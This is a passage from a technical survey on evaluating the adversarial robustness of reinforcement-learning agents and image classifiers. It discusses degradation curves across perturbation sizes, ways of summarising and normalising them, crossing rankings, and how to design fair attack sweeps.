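| Hopper, 0.075 | Smoothness penalty | 3,555 | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 | – |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Radial | 3,487 | 1,004 | 859 | 820 | – |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Advis | 2,600 | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 | – |
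| Walker2d, 0.05 | Smoothness penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 410 | 107 | – |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 542 | 476 | – |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 | – |

The researchers don't say whether they retrained the policies for each test epsilon. The returns at the usual epsilons match those in the main experiments, so they probably attacked the same policies at every epsilon. If they did retrain them, each row gives results for three different policies and doesn't show how one policy degrades as epsilon grows.

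Assuming the policies weren't retrained for each test epsilon, the Advis policy's performance on Walker2d falls quickly beyond the training epsilon. It keeps 69% of its clean return at 0.05, 42% at 0.075 and 20% at 0.10. Its lead over the policy trained with the smoothness penalty also shrinks, from 2,387 points at 0.05 to 803 at 0.10. On Hopper, that lead falls from 250 points at the training epsilon to 37 at 0.10, and the curves might have crossed at a slightly larger epsilon.

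The Radial policy on Hopper, by contrast, has already lost 71% of its clean return at a test epsilon of 0.05, below its training value of 0.075. Training against perturbations of a given size therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy can withstand them. Between 0.075 and 0.10, its return falls only from 859 to 820, because it is already close to its lowest level and not because the policy is robust.

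On HalfCheetah, the largest test epsilon equals the training epsilon, so the sweep doesn't show whether the Radial policy is robust or its attackers failed.

The sweep also uses only one family of attacks, and another family produced a lower return at one of the same points. In the main experiments, an SA-RL attacker reduced the Advis policy's return on Walker2d to 2,155 at an epsilon of 0.05, compared with 3,190 under Robust Sarsa. Because 2,155 is less than half the policy's clean return, the critical epsilon is at most 0.05, although the sweep alone would place it between 0.05 and 0.075.

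### An earlier sweep with random attacks

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, tried to avoid losing clean return by training a small set of policies instead of one. After each episode, the agent shifts its choice towards the policies that have earned the most. It can settle on a policy with a high clean return under a weak attack, and on a more cautious policy under a strong one. In their experiments, the agent found the best of its policies within 800 episodes, so researchers who test such an agent should state whether their results include the returns earned while it was still adapting.

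The paper tested deliberate attacks at a single epsilon per task, the customary one, and varied the size only for random attacks. It reports that its method did consistently better than the alternatives across the range of random attack sizes.

A sweep over epsilon with random attacks may cover only the plateau of the curve, where the policy with the highest clean return usually also has the highest return under attack. At the customary epsilons, 15 of the 16 policies that Liu and colleagues compared lost less than 4% of their clean return under random perturbations. Under PA-AD, the strongest attack in the comparison, losses ranged from 8% to 96%. Liu and colleagues' method had the highest clean return on all four tasks, so testing whether its advantage lasts beyond the training epsilon would have required training attackers such as PA-AD at larger epsilons.

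### Reading a test at a single epsilon

Many papers test a policy only at its training epsilon. This shows whether training achieved its target, within the limits of the attacks used. But two policies trained at 0.05 could both score 3,000 there and then score 2,900 and 400 at 0.06, and a test at 0.05 wouldn't reveal the difference. The test does give some information about smaller perturbations, because the worst-case return at 0.03 can't be lower than at 0.05.

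A fixed epsilon is a legitimate specification when something in the deployed system limits the perturbations. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which restricts how strongly and how often it can act. For example, a robot might measure its knee angle with two independent sensors and shut down safely if they differ by more than 0.02 radians. An attacker who controls one sensor can't shift its reading much further than that without triggering the shutdown. If the angle's standard deviation is 0.2 radians, this limit corresponds to a normalised epsilon of 0.1 for that reading, and the policy's return at 0.2 doesn't matter for this attack.

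The reply holds only if the perturbation limit is real and the test uses the same limit for each sensor. The usual MuJoCo values aren't based on measured sensor limits. An error in the assumed limit can also greatly reduce the return. If the true limit on Walker2d were 0.075 instead of 0.05, the Advis policy's return under the Robust Sarsa attack would be 1,936, about 40% lower than at its training epsilon.

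## Turning a curve into a number or a ranking

A degradation curve shows a policy's return at each tested perturbation size, but a results table or leaderboard usually has room for only one number per policy. Researchers can reduce the curve to one number in several reasonable ways, and these can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

The invented returns below are the lowest that any attack found against two policies for the same task, with the same norm, units and exposure.

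| Epsilon | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| 0.05 | 4,800 | 4,100 |
| 0.10 | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.15 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 2,600 |

Policy A has the higher return up to 0.10, and policy B does from 0.15 upward. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross just above 0.10, at a return of about 3,880. A is therefore the better choice against an attacker limited to 0.05, and B is better against one limited to 0.20.

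### Six summaries of the same two curves

Let $J(\epsilon)$ be the return at size epsilon, and let $\epsilon_0 = 0, \epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_K$ be the tested sizes.

| Summary | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at 0.10 | $J(0.10)$ | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| Percentage drop at 0.10 | $100\,(J(0)-J(0.10))/J(0)$ | 20% | 7% |
| Critical epsilon for half the clean return | smallest $\epsilon$ with $J(\epsilon) < J(0)/2$ | about 0.13 | above 0.20 |
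| Area up to 0.20 | $\sum_k \tfrac12 (J(\epsilon_k)+J(\epsilon_{k+1}))(\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k)$ | 652.5 | 745 |
| Normalised area up to 0.20 | area divided by $0.20 \times J(0)$ | 0.653 | 0.887 |
| Worst drop between neighbouring sizes | $\max_k \,(J(\epsilon_k)-J(\epsilon_{k+1}))$ | 2,500 | 900 |

The return at a single epsilon takes the least work to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the return at slightly larger ones. A leads by 100 points at an epsilon of 0.10 but trails by 2,000 at 0.15.

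Even at a single epsilon, the ranking can depend on which statistic of the returns a tester reports. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tests Hopper policies, trained with the A3C algorithm, under Robust Sarsa attacks. The smoothness penalty beats Radial on the lowest return, 992 to 955, but Radial leads on the average of the worst 5% of returns, 1,016 to 999. Both differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations, so neither ranking is reliable.

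The percentage drop helps compare an attack's effect on tasks with different reward scales. But it can favour a policy that earns less. At 0.10, policy A loses 20% of its clean return and policy B only 7%, although A still earns more. A robot that stands still and collects 100 points whatever it observes has a drop of 0%.

An engineer can compare the critical epsilon directly with the error of a real sensor, but choosing the level of return is difficult. At a level of 4,500, B fails without any attack, while A lasts until an epsilon of about 0.07. At a level of 2,500, A fails at about 0.13, while B is still above the level at 0.20. The ranking reverses at about 3,880, where the curves cross, so choosing a level favours one policy just as choosing an epsilon does. The critical epsilon can also come out as "above 0.20", which a tester can't average with other numbers.

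*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* also starts from the loss instead of the perturbation, because epsilon doesn't translate directly into lost performance. It calculates how far an attacker may move the observations to cause a chosen level of degradation. In its experiments, the resulting loss of discounted return was generally close to the chosen level. But the limits on the perturbation differ between states and between readings, so they don't give a single critical epsilon.

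The area under the curve uses every tested size, so one unusual measurement affects it less. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the curve's mean height, which is easier to read because it is in units of return. Up to 0.10, the mean height is 4,650 for A and 4,075 for B. Up to 0.20, it is 3,263 for A and 3,725 for B. The ranking therefore depends on where the sweep stops, and it reverses at a larger perturbation size than the one where the curves cross. A sweep that stops at 0.15 still puts A ahead, by 4,017 to 3,950, even though A's return at 0.15 is less than half of B's. A's higher returns at small perturbations keep its mean above B's until the range reaches about 0.155.

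The worst drop between neighbouring sizes shows sudden collapses that the area averages away, but it depends on the spacing of the sweep. Without the measurements at 0.05 and 0.15, A's worst drop would be 3,500 instead of 2,500, and B's would be 1,300 instead of 900. Dividing each drop by the gap between sizes doesn't remove this dependence. If A's whole drop of 2,500 happens near 0.12, a sweep in steps of 0.05 gives a slope of 50,000 per unit of epsilon, and a sweep in steps of 0.01 gives 250,000. The measure also favours policies that earn little without an attack. A policy that earns 800 without an attack and nothing at any larger size has a worst drop of 800, which is better than B's 900.

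### Dividing by the clean return or by a fixed scale

To average results over several tasks, researchers have to put the areas on a common scale. The choice of denominator can change the ranking.

*RoAd-RL* divides the area under an agent's curve by that agent's own clean area. By this measure, B beats A on both ranges, by 0.970 to 0.930 up to 0.10 and by 0.887 to 0.653 up to 0.20. But A earns more than B at every tested size up to 0.10, so A is the better choice against an attacker limited to 0.10.

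Zhang, Tan and colleagues call the measure in their *ARB4WM* benchmark "clean-normalized", but they divide by a fixed number:

$$\mathrm{nAUC} = \frac{\text{area}}{(\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0)\,C_B},$$

where $C_B$ is 1,000 for scores on the DeepMind Control Suite and 1 for success rates on the robot-arm tasks. The denominator is the same for every agent, so it doesn't adjust for how well each agent performs without an attack. The four agents' average clean scores on the Control Suite tasks were 943 for Dreamer, 929 for R2-Dreamer, 903 for Dreamer-InfoNCE and 859 for Dreamer-Pro. If Dreamer-Pro lost nothing under attack, it would score 0.859. Dreamer could lose about 9% of its area and still tie with it.

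A fixed scale is reasonable for comparing which agent performs best under attack, and it always ranks agent A above agent B when A's curve is higher throughout the range. It is the wrong measure of the share of clean performance an agent loses. If Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro both scored 0.60, Dreamer would have kept 64% of its clean performance and Dreamer-Pro 70%, but a reader who took "clean-normalized" literally would conclude that they had lost equal shares.

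Publishing the clean return next to a fixed-scale score lets readers calculate the ratio themselves. The ratio alone doesn't let them recover the return.

### When ratios fail

A ratio to the clean return makes sense only if the clean return is positive and well above zero. In the Reacher task, the arm loses points for its distance from the target, so its return is negative. The strongest attack in the 2020 experiments cut the undefended agent's return from −4.4 to −27.9. Dividing the attacked return by the clean return gives 6.3, which would normally mean the attack had made the agent six times better. The percentage drop is about −530%.

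A clean return close to zero causes a different problem, because it turns small changes in points into huge ratios. On LunarLander, *RoAd-RL* tested a defence that clips unusual observations. The normalised areas were about −0.5 for the defended DQN agent and between −16.4 and −16.7 for the defended PPO agent. The PPO agent's score hardly differs between the three attacks, so the defence itself must cause most of the PPO agent's loss.

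The PPO agent's ratio of −16.6 is probably so extreme because its clean return was close to zero, so these figures don't show that the defence harmed it more than 30 times as much. The benchmark describes the agent as operating near a random baseline. If its defended return averaged −200, its clean return would have been only about 12 points. If its clean return had instead been near its best training reward of 122.5, its defended return would have averaged about −2,000, which is hard to believe in a game where the penalty for a crash is 100 points. The same loss in points would have given a much less extreme ratio for a better agent.

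Zhang, Tan and colleagues use a ratio with a similar weakness to measure how well a defence works. They divide the return the defence restores by the return the attack removed. Suppose an agent scores 930 without an attack, 925 under attack, and 915 under attack with the defence. The recovery is −10/5, or −2. If the attack had reduced the score to 430 and the defence had again lowered it by 10 points, the recovery would be −0.02. The average of the two is determined almost entirely by the weaker attack.

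Work on other questions in reinforcement learning offers several repairs. *R2R2* (2026), which compares learning algorithms, measures the change relative to the absolute value of a baseline score:

$$\hat S = 1 + \frac{S - S_{\mathrm{base}}}{|S_{\mathrm{base}}|}.$$

With the clean return as the baseline, the attacked Reacher agent scores −4.3, so a worse return now gives a lower score. But when the baseline is positive, the formula is the same as the ordinary ratio, so it wouldn't help with the LunarLander agent.

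A more common repair subtracts the return of a policy that acts at random. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses

$$Z_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{Z - Z_0}{Z_1 - Z_0},$$

where $Z_0$ is the random policy's return and $Z_1$ is that of a policy with ordinary training. A score of 0 then means no better than chance, whatever the sign of the rewards.

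*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula with an optimal policy's return as $Z_1$, and lists values for many tasks. For HalfCheetah, they are −289 for random actions and 10,574 for the optimal policy. On this scale, the WocaR-RL policy whose return fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack would go from 0.55 to 0.02, which is still slightly better than random.

An attacker can make a policy do much worse than random, so scores can fall below the range of 0 to 1 that the 2025 paper gives for its scale, though that range may hold for ordinary training. On Ant, the random return is −70 and the optimum is 3,942, while PA-AD cut one undefended policy's return to −2,580. That gives a score of about −0.63, assuming the two versions of the task have similar rewards. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips such scores to the range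 from 0 to 1 before multiplying them by 1,000. Clipping does little harm when comparing trained agents, but it hides the lowest part of a degradation curve, because an attack that reduces a policy to random behaviour and one that makes it far worse both score 0.

Subtracting the random return also fails if the reference policy is close to random, because the denominator is then almost zero. If the reference is worse than random, the sign flips again. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) handles part of this problem by inverting the ratio when both the tested agent and the reference do worse than random. If the reference is 10 points below random, an agent 20 points below random scores 0.5 and one 1 point below scores 10, so the better agent scores higher. But an agent 1 point above random scores −0.1, because its ratio is not inverted. A curve that passed through random performance would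 therefore jump, and the area under it would be meaningless.

Comparing two policies on one task requires none of these repairs, because their mean heights are in the same units and the difference between them makes sense even when both are negative.

### Crossing curves in image classification

Researchers have studied unstable rankings most closely in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing the score at one epsilon with a function of epsilon. Their robustness curve gives the share of inputs that the classifier already misclassifies or would misclassify under some perturbation of size epsilon or less. It starts at the ordinary error rate and rises, so it is a degradation curve turned upside down.

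They also defined a margin curve, which gives the share of inputs whose answer a perturbation can change, whether or not the original answer was right. A classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable but not very useful, like the coin-flipping agent. Its margin curve is zero at every epsilon, and its robustness curve stays flat at its error rate.

For linear classifiers, Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve along the epsilon axis. For other classifiers, the shape can change too, so the same classifier can appear to fail suddenly under one norm and gradually under another. In their example, the boundary between two classes is curved, and the data points all lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from it. The error jumps from 0% to 100% at a single $\ell_2$ perturbation size, but climbs in several steps under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$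 norms.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) checked whether the curves of published models cross. The table below gives error rates under attack for models trained with four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. AT trains on attacked images, KW minimises a provable bound on the loss, and the two MMR methods push the boundaries between classes away from the training images.

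| Epsilon ($\ell_\infty$) | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

AT ranks first of the four at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three sizes are within the usual range for CIFAR-10. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one size.

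Testing at a few more sizes reduces the risk of missing a crossing but can't remove it. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, one can construct a data set and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every size in one list and the second has the lower error at every size in the other. The construction places the data along a line, with some points close to the first classifier's boundary, others close to the second's, and the distances alternating between the two groups. As epsilon grows, the two classifiers alternate in misclassifying more points, so the lead can be made to change any number of times.

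The theorem also covers agents, because classifying an image is a one-step task with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Real curves do cross, though probably not so often. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one defence had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training at an epsilon of 0.05 and lower accuracy at 0.15. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have larger certified radii. It reports that, without added noise, these agents have an advantage at budgets of 0.8 and up under PGD, but only above 1.2 under APGD, a variant that spreads the budget over more steps. The perturbation size at which the order changes can therefore depend on the attack.

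*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also reports the median size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. This median is a critical epsilon because accuracy falls to 50% at that size.

### An index without a reference epsilon

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tried to rank defences by their whole curves. It tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and first ranked them with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking across the range of $\ell_2$ sizes. On ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places across the range of $\ell_\infty$ sizes.

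Rank is a coarse measure because models can swap places over a trivial difference. In the study's own attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, the top two models classified 54.1% and 54.0% of 1,000 images correctly, a difference of one image. Rankings at very large perturbation sizes are also uninformative if every model has collapsed. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents. When it compressed the models' weights to four bits, success rates on a simulated shopping task fell below 10%, and the remaining differences between policies were little indication of their robustness.

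To replace the single-epsilon ranking, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index. They calculate it in four steps:

1. For each model and image, several attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. Call its size $d$, with $d = 0$ if the model is already wrong.
2. The model's accuracy at epsilon is the share of images for which $d$ is larger than epsilon. One set of searches therefore gives the whole curve.
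3. For each image, the researchers take the largest $d$ among all the models. The resulting curve, the defence frontier, belongs to an imaginary model that handles each image as well as the best real one.
4. The index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

They apply the same idea to attacks. The attack frontier uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image, and the Attack Optimality Index compares how much area one attack removes with how much the frontier removes. An index of 1 means the attack matches the best combination. A tester could do something similar for policy A. If all the attacks together reduce its mean height from 5,000 to 3,263, and one attack alone reduces it to 3,700, that attack causes about 75% of the known damage.

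The Defense Optimality Index doesn't require a reference epsilon, but it still involves a choice about which sizes matter. Each image adds to the curve until epsilon reaches $d$, the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on that image, so its contribution to the area is proportional to $d$. The area is therefore the average $d$ across images. Since the denominator is the same for every model, ranking models by the index is the same as ranking them by this average.

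Suppose model P needs perturbations of 0.02 and 0.20 to fail on two images, and model Q needs 0.08 on both. The averages are 0.11 for P and 0.08 for Q, so P ranks first. If the area were measured only up to 0.10, P would have 0.06 and Q would have 0.08, so Q would rank first. Q would also rank first by geometric mean, which counts equal percentage changes in epsilon equally and gives 0.08 for Q and 0.063 for P. The published index uses the whole curve and weights every unit of epsilon equally, which favours models that withstand very large perturbations on some images.

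In the results, a CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_1$ perturbations ranks third by the index under the $\ell_2$ norm but 14th at the usual $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, where it classifies 62.2% of images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the leader. The ImageNet model that ranks first at 4/255 is fourth by the index. The old single-epsilon ranking is more useful than the index to someone who expects attackers to stay within those sizes.

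Scionis and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that an area can't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations and that users should consider which part of the curve matters to them. They also rank the models separately for each norm, and the rankings differ widely. The best CIFAR-10 model under $\ell_\infty$ is in the bottom half under the other three norms. In six of the eight combinations of norm and data set, tripling the attackers' computation left the order unchanged. This check varied only the strength of the attacks, so a different range or weighting could still change the order. All the attacks follow gradients, so the index can also overrate models whose gradients are masked.

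### What changes when the subject is an agent

An image has one smallest perturbation size that makes a classifier fail, but an episode has no single equivalent, because its return can fall by any amount and the attacker chooses a new perturbation at every step. A tester therefore has to choose a return threshold and find the smallest epsilon that pushes the agent below it, and the result depends on the threshold. If the environment or the policy is stochastic, an attack with the same epsilon may succeed in one episode and fail in another from the same starting state.

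The method fits best when the outcome is a success or failure, such as whether a robot falls, and nothing is random. Each starting position then has its own threshold, the smallest epsilon at which the best attacker makes the robot fall. The share of positions whose threshold is above a given epsilon, plotted against epsilon, forms a curve like a classifier's. But finding each threshold means searching over attacks on whole episodes. If the attackers are trained, the tester may need to train new ones at every perturbation size, whereas with an image the tester can shrink a perturbation until it stops working.

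A classifier's curve also has a natural end, because its accuracy eventually reaches zero and a wider range then adds nothing to the area. An agent's curve levels off at a floor that may be positive or negative, so the area keeps changing as the range grows, and the mean height slowly approaches the floor. Suppose that immediately after 0.20, A falls to a floor of 400 and B to a floor of −300. B has the larger area up to 0.20, but A overtakes it once the range reaches about 0.33. Over a long enough range, the ranking by area depends only on the policies' floors.

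Risse and colleagues suggest setting the scale for images by measuring how far apart images of different classes are. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance they found was 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can be robust beyond half the smallest distance, because an attacker can move both images to their midpoint, where the classifier can't be right about both. Robustness at 0.3 is therefore a reasonable aim for handwritten digits, where the smallest distance is 0.88, but impossible for the traffic signs. For a walking robot, the best torque changes continuously with the observation, so there are no separate classes whose distance could set a limit.

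The tester therefore has to choose the range and the weights, and can do so openly with a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, J(\epsilon_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Putting all the weight on one perturbation size gives the return at that size, and spreading it evenly over the range gives roughly the mean return. If $w_k$ is the probability that the attacker's limit is $\epsilon_k$, and the curve shows worst-case returns, then $S$ is the expected worst-case return.

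Suppose the attacker's limit is 0.05 with a probability of 70%, 0.10 with 20% and 0.20 with 10%. Policy A then scores 4,210 and policy B scores 3,910. If the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%, A scores 3,350 and B scores 3,610. When one policy's curve is higher at every tested size, that policy ranks first under any set of weights, so the tester can rank the two without knowing the attacker's limit.

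## Designing a sweep that makes attacks and policies comparable

A ranking of two policies is only as reliable as the robustness curves it is based on. If a laboratory uses different units for each policy, or searches harder for attacks on one of them, no summary formula can correct the comparison. The laboratory can prevent this mostly through decisions it makes before running the first attack.

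The examples below use an invented walking robot with 17 sensor readings, 6 joint motors and a clean return of 4,000.

### State what the attacker can do

Carlini and colleagues say every test should start from a threat model that states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to disprove. For an agent, the capabilities include the target (observations, actions, physics or reward), the norm, the units and the exposure. A complete threat model for the walking robot might read: "The attacker wants to minimise the return. At every step it may change each of the 17 normalised readings by at most epsilon. It has the policy's weights, the code of any defence and the true state."

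An attack that goes beyond these limits doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical use. The attacker should know how the defence works, but the defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. New random noise at each step meets these conditions, but a fixed offset added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

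Software can force testers to make these choices explicitly. *Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which the user chooses what to disturb, whether the disturbance is random or adversarial, and whether it acts at fixed intervals or at random times. The user also chooses whether to apply it during training or only in the test. Such software makes a set-up easier to repeat, but an epsilon of 0.1 on observations still has no fixed relation to an epsilon of 0.1 on actions.

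### Choose the range and the sizes

The smallest non-zero epsilon should be about as large as the sensors' normal errors. A policy that fails at that epsilon isn't ready for use even without an attacker. The largest epsilon should bring the return down to the floor. For example, if the robot's sensor errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 in normalised units and its return reaches the floor at an epsilon of about 0.64, the non-zero values should run from about 0.02 to about 0.64.

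Doubling from 0.02 gives six sizes: 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. Six evenly spaced sizes up to 0.64 would start at about 0.11, but this robot has already lost half its return by 0.08. Logarithmic spacing is therefore safer when the tester doesn't know roughly where the drop will come. Even spacing works well for a narrow range, such as when a safety check limits sensor errors to 0.10.

The tester then adds sizes where the curve drops, for example at the midpoint of any interval in which the return falls by more than 20% of the clean return, here 800 points. Between 0.04 and 0.08 the return falls from 3,550 to 1,900, so the tester adds 0.06 and measures 2,950. The return still falls by 1,050 between 0.06 and 0.08, so the tester adds 0.07 and measures 2,450. The two extra sizes show that the measured return falls below 2,000 between 0.07 and 0.08, where the original sizes could only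 place this point between 0.04 and 0.08.

It's best to fix the rule for adding perturbation sizes before seeing any results, and to run every added size on every policy in the comparison. Otherwise one policy's area under the curve and worst drop are computed on a finer grid than another's. The tested sizes should include the training epsilon, and a vertical line on the plot should mark it so readers can see which part of the curve lies beyond the sizes the policy trained on.

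### Tune the attacks for each policy and size

Carlini and colleagues warn against running published attacks with their default settings, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings against older defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested how well strong attack settings carry over between policies. It ran PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against policies from six defences and listed the strongest 5% (about 22) for each policy. It compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The overlap was low, so an attack tuned on one policy and reused on another can make the second look more robust than it is.

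That experiment compared policies, not perturbation sizes, but attack settings tuned at an epsilon of 0.04 may fail at 0.16 for similar reasons. A larger epsilon lets the attacker reach observations where the policy behaves quite differently. At each size, the tester can start the search from the best settings and trained attackers from neighbouring sizes, then add new candidates.

Random search can reduce the number of combinations to test. If 5% of all combinations are strong, a random sample of 14 has a 51% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 56 has a 94% chance. The same paper tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 combinations for Robust Sarsa, against policies trained to resist PA-AD. None found a stronger attack than the full grid of 144, but larger searches came closer. The tester should try the same number of combinations on every policy, since a policy that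 faces 50 attackers will usually look weaker than one that faces five.

The plot should show the lower envelope as the main result and each attack's curve as a thinner line. If someone later finds a bug in one attack, readers can then work out the envelope without that attack.

### Compare attacks on different targets

Suppose the tester also attacks the robot's actions, with epsilon measured as a fraction of each motor's maximum torque. The table gives the values of epsilon at which the return falls to half its clean value.

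| Target | Typical natural error | Deliberate attack | Random noise | Noise size divided by attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Actions | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |

The numbers 0.08 and 0.25 have different units, so they don't show that the robot is three times as sensitive to sensor errors as to motor errors. Several methods can put the two attacks on a common scale, but each can mislead.

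Dividing by the natural error gives 4 for observations and 5 for actions. Engineers can interpret these ratios easily, but calculating them requires measured errors, which a simulator doesn't have. Also, if the owner fits sensors ten times as accurate, the same observation attack becomes 40 times the natural error. The robot then looks far more robust, although an attacker who controls the sensor cable can do as much harm as before.

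Matching by damage treats an observation epsilon of 0.08 as equivalent to an action epsilon of 0.25, because both halve the return. This helps when choosing settings for a later experiment, such as training against two attacks of similar severity. But the ratio of action epsilon to observation epsilon is specific to one policy and one level of damage. Another policy might lose half its return at an observation epsilon of 0.10 and an action epsilon of 0.20, which changes the ratio from about 3.1 to 2. Matching by damage also can't show which target is more vulnerable, since it makes the two attacks equally harmful by definition.

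The last column shows how large random errors have to be, relative to deliberate ones, to halve the return. The ratio is five for sensor errors and two for torque errors. It has no units, and it measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the errors carefully. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes the necessary baseline, uniform noise with the same epsilon, alongside attacks that maximise the change in action, the predicted safety cost or the predicted reward.

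A tester could instead divide the attack's damage by the noise's damage at one perturbation size, but that ratio is unstable when noise does almost nothing. At an observation epsilon of 0.08, the attack removes 2,100 points and noise removes 70, a ratio of 30. If sampling error had put the noise loss at 20 or 120, the ratio would have been 105 or 17.5.

Part of the difference between the ratios of 5 and 2 may come from the number of inputs. By the $\sqrt{3n}$ estimate for small perturbations, deliberate errors have 7.1 times the effect of random ones with 17 readings, but only 4.2 times with 6 torques. A weak attack also lowers the ratio. If a better action attack halved the return at 0.10, the ratio for actions would also be 5.

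A higher ratio does not mean a greater danger either. If the attacker can shift the sensor readings by at most 0.05 and the torques by at most 0.30, the robot keeps more than half its return under the tested observation attacks but loses more than half under the action attacks. The owner should therefore protect the motors first, even though their ratio is lower.

A sweep can also give each attack the same resources. Pan and colleagues list which part of the system each attack changes, what the attacker must know, whether the attack queries the policy, and whether it runs fast enough for real-time use. One of their attacks estimates the policy's gradient from queries alone, by moving each input slightly up and slightly down. This takes two queries per input, so each step requires 34 queries for the walking robot and 56,448 for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs. They rate this attack as too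 slow for real-time use. A faster version computes perturbations for a few selected frames and reuses them on similar frames nearby.

CPU-hours and query counts depend on the software and hardware, and they don't measure how much access an attack requires. Adding weight to a robot's leg takes almost no computing, but someone has to get hold of the robot. Also, an attacker needs to be trained only once, whereas a query-based attack has to make new queries at every step.

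Attacks on the physics can also differ from observation attacks in timing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* lists some work that varies physical parameters only between episodes. An observation attacker who adapts at every step has far more choices than an attacker who sets the leg's mass once per episode. A fair comparison should either let both adapt or make both commit at the start of the episode, for instance by limiting the observation attacker to one constant sensor offset.

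The safest option is to compare policies on one attack target at a time, either observations or actions. Suppose policy P loses half its return at an observation epsilon of 0.08 or an action epsilon of 0.25, and policy Q does so at 0.10 or 0.20. Q withstands larger observation attacks and P withstands larger action attacks, and neither comparison requires converting between the two epsilons. This gives no overall winner, so anyone choosing between P and Q has to decide how likely each kind of attack is and how large it could be.

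### Decide how many policies and episodes to test

To evaluate one trained policy, such as one already installed on a robot, a tester can run it for many episodes. To show that one training method is more robust than another, the tester needs several policies per method, because retraining with a different random seed can produce a quite different policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

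If a tester trains $N$ policies and runs $M$ episodes on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NM}},$$

where $\sigma_\pi$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean returns and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With $\sigma_\pi$ at 600 and $\sigma_e$ at 1,500, five policies with 200 episodes each give a standard error of 272. Running ten times as many episodes lowers it only to 269. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 20 policies lowers it to 142, though the tester then has to train attackers against 20 policies instead of five.

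A "seed" can refer to a training run or to a set of test episodes. *RoAd-RL* uses three seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each epsilon, but these seeds control the test episodes of one trained agent per algorithm and task. They don't measure how much retraining the agents would change the results.

*RoAd-RL* does use its episode seeds well. It calculates the seed of each episode as

$$s_{\mathrm{ep}} = (10007\,s + \ell) \bmod 2^{31},$$

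where $s$ is the experiment's seed and $\ell$ is the number of the episode. Episode 5 under seed 2 therefore has the seed 20,019 at every epsilon, since the formula doesn't contain epsilon. If the environment uses that seed to choose the starting position, every perturbation size faces the same set of positions.

Using the same episode seeds at every perturbation size gives more precise estimates of the differences between sizes. If returns have a standard deviation of 1,500 and each of two sizes is tested on 200 separate episodes, the difference between the means has a standard error of 150. If the episodes share seeds and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 67. The benefit shrinks at large perturbation sizes, where the attack pushes the robot onto a different path soon after the start. Shared seeds can also make a curve look more reliable than it is, because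 an unusually easy set of starting positions raises every point and leaves the curve smooth.

### Report intervals around the averages

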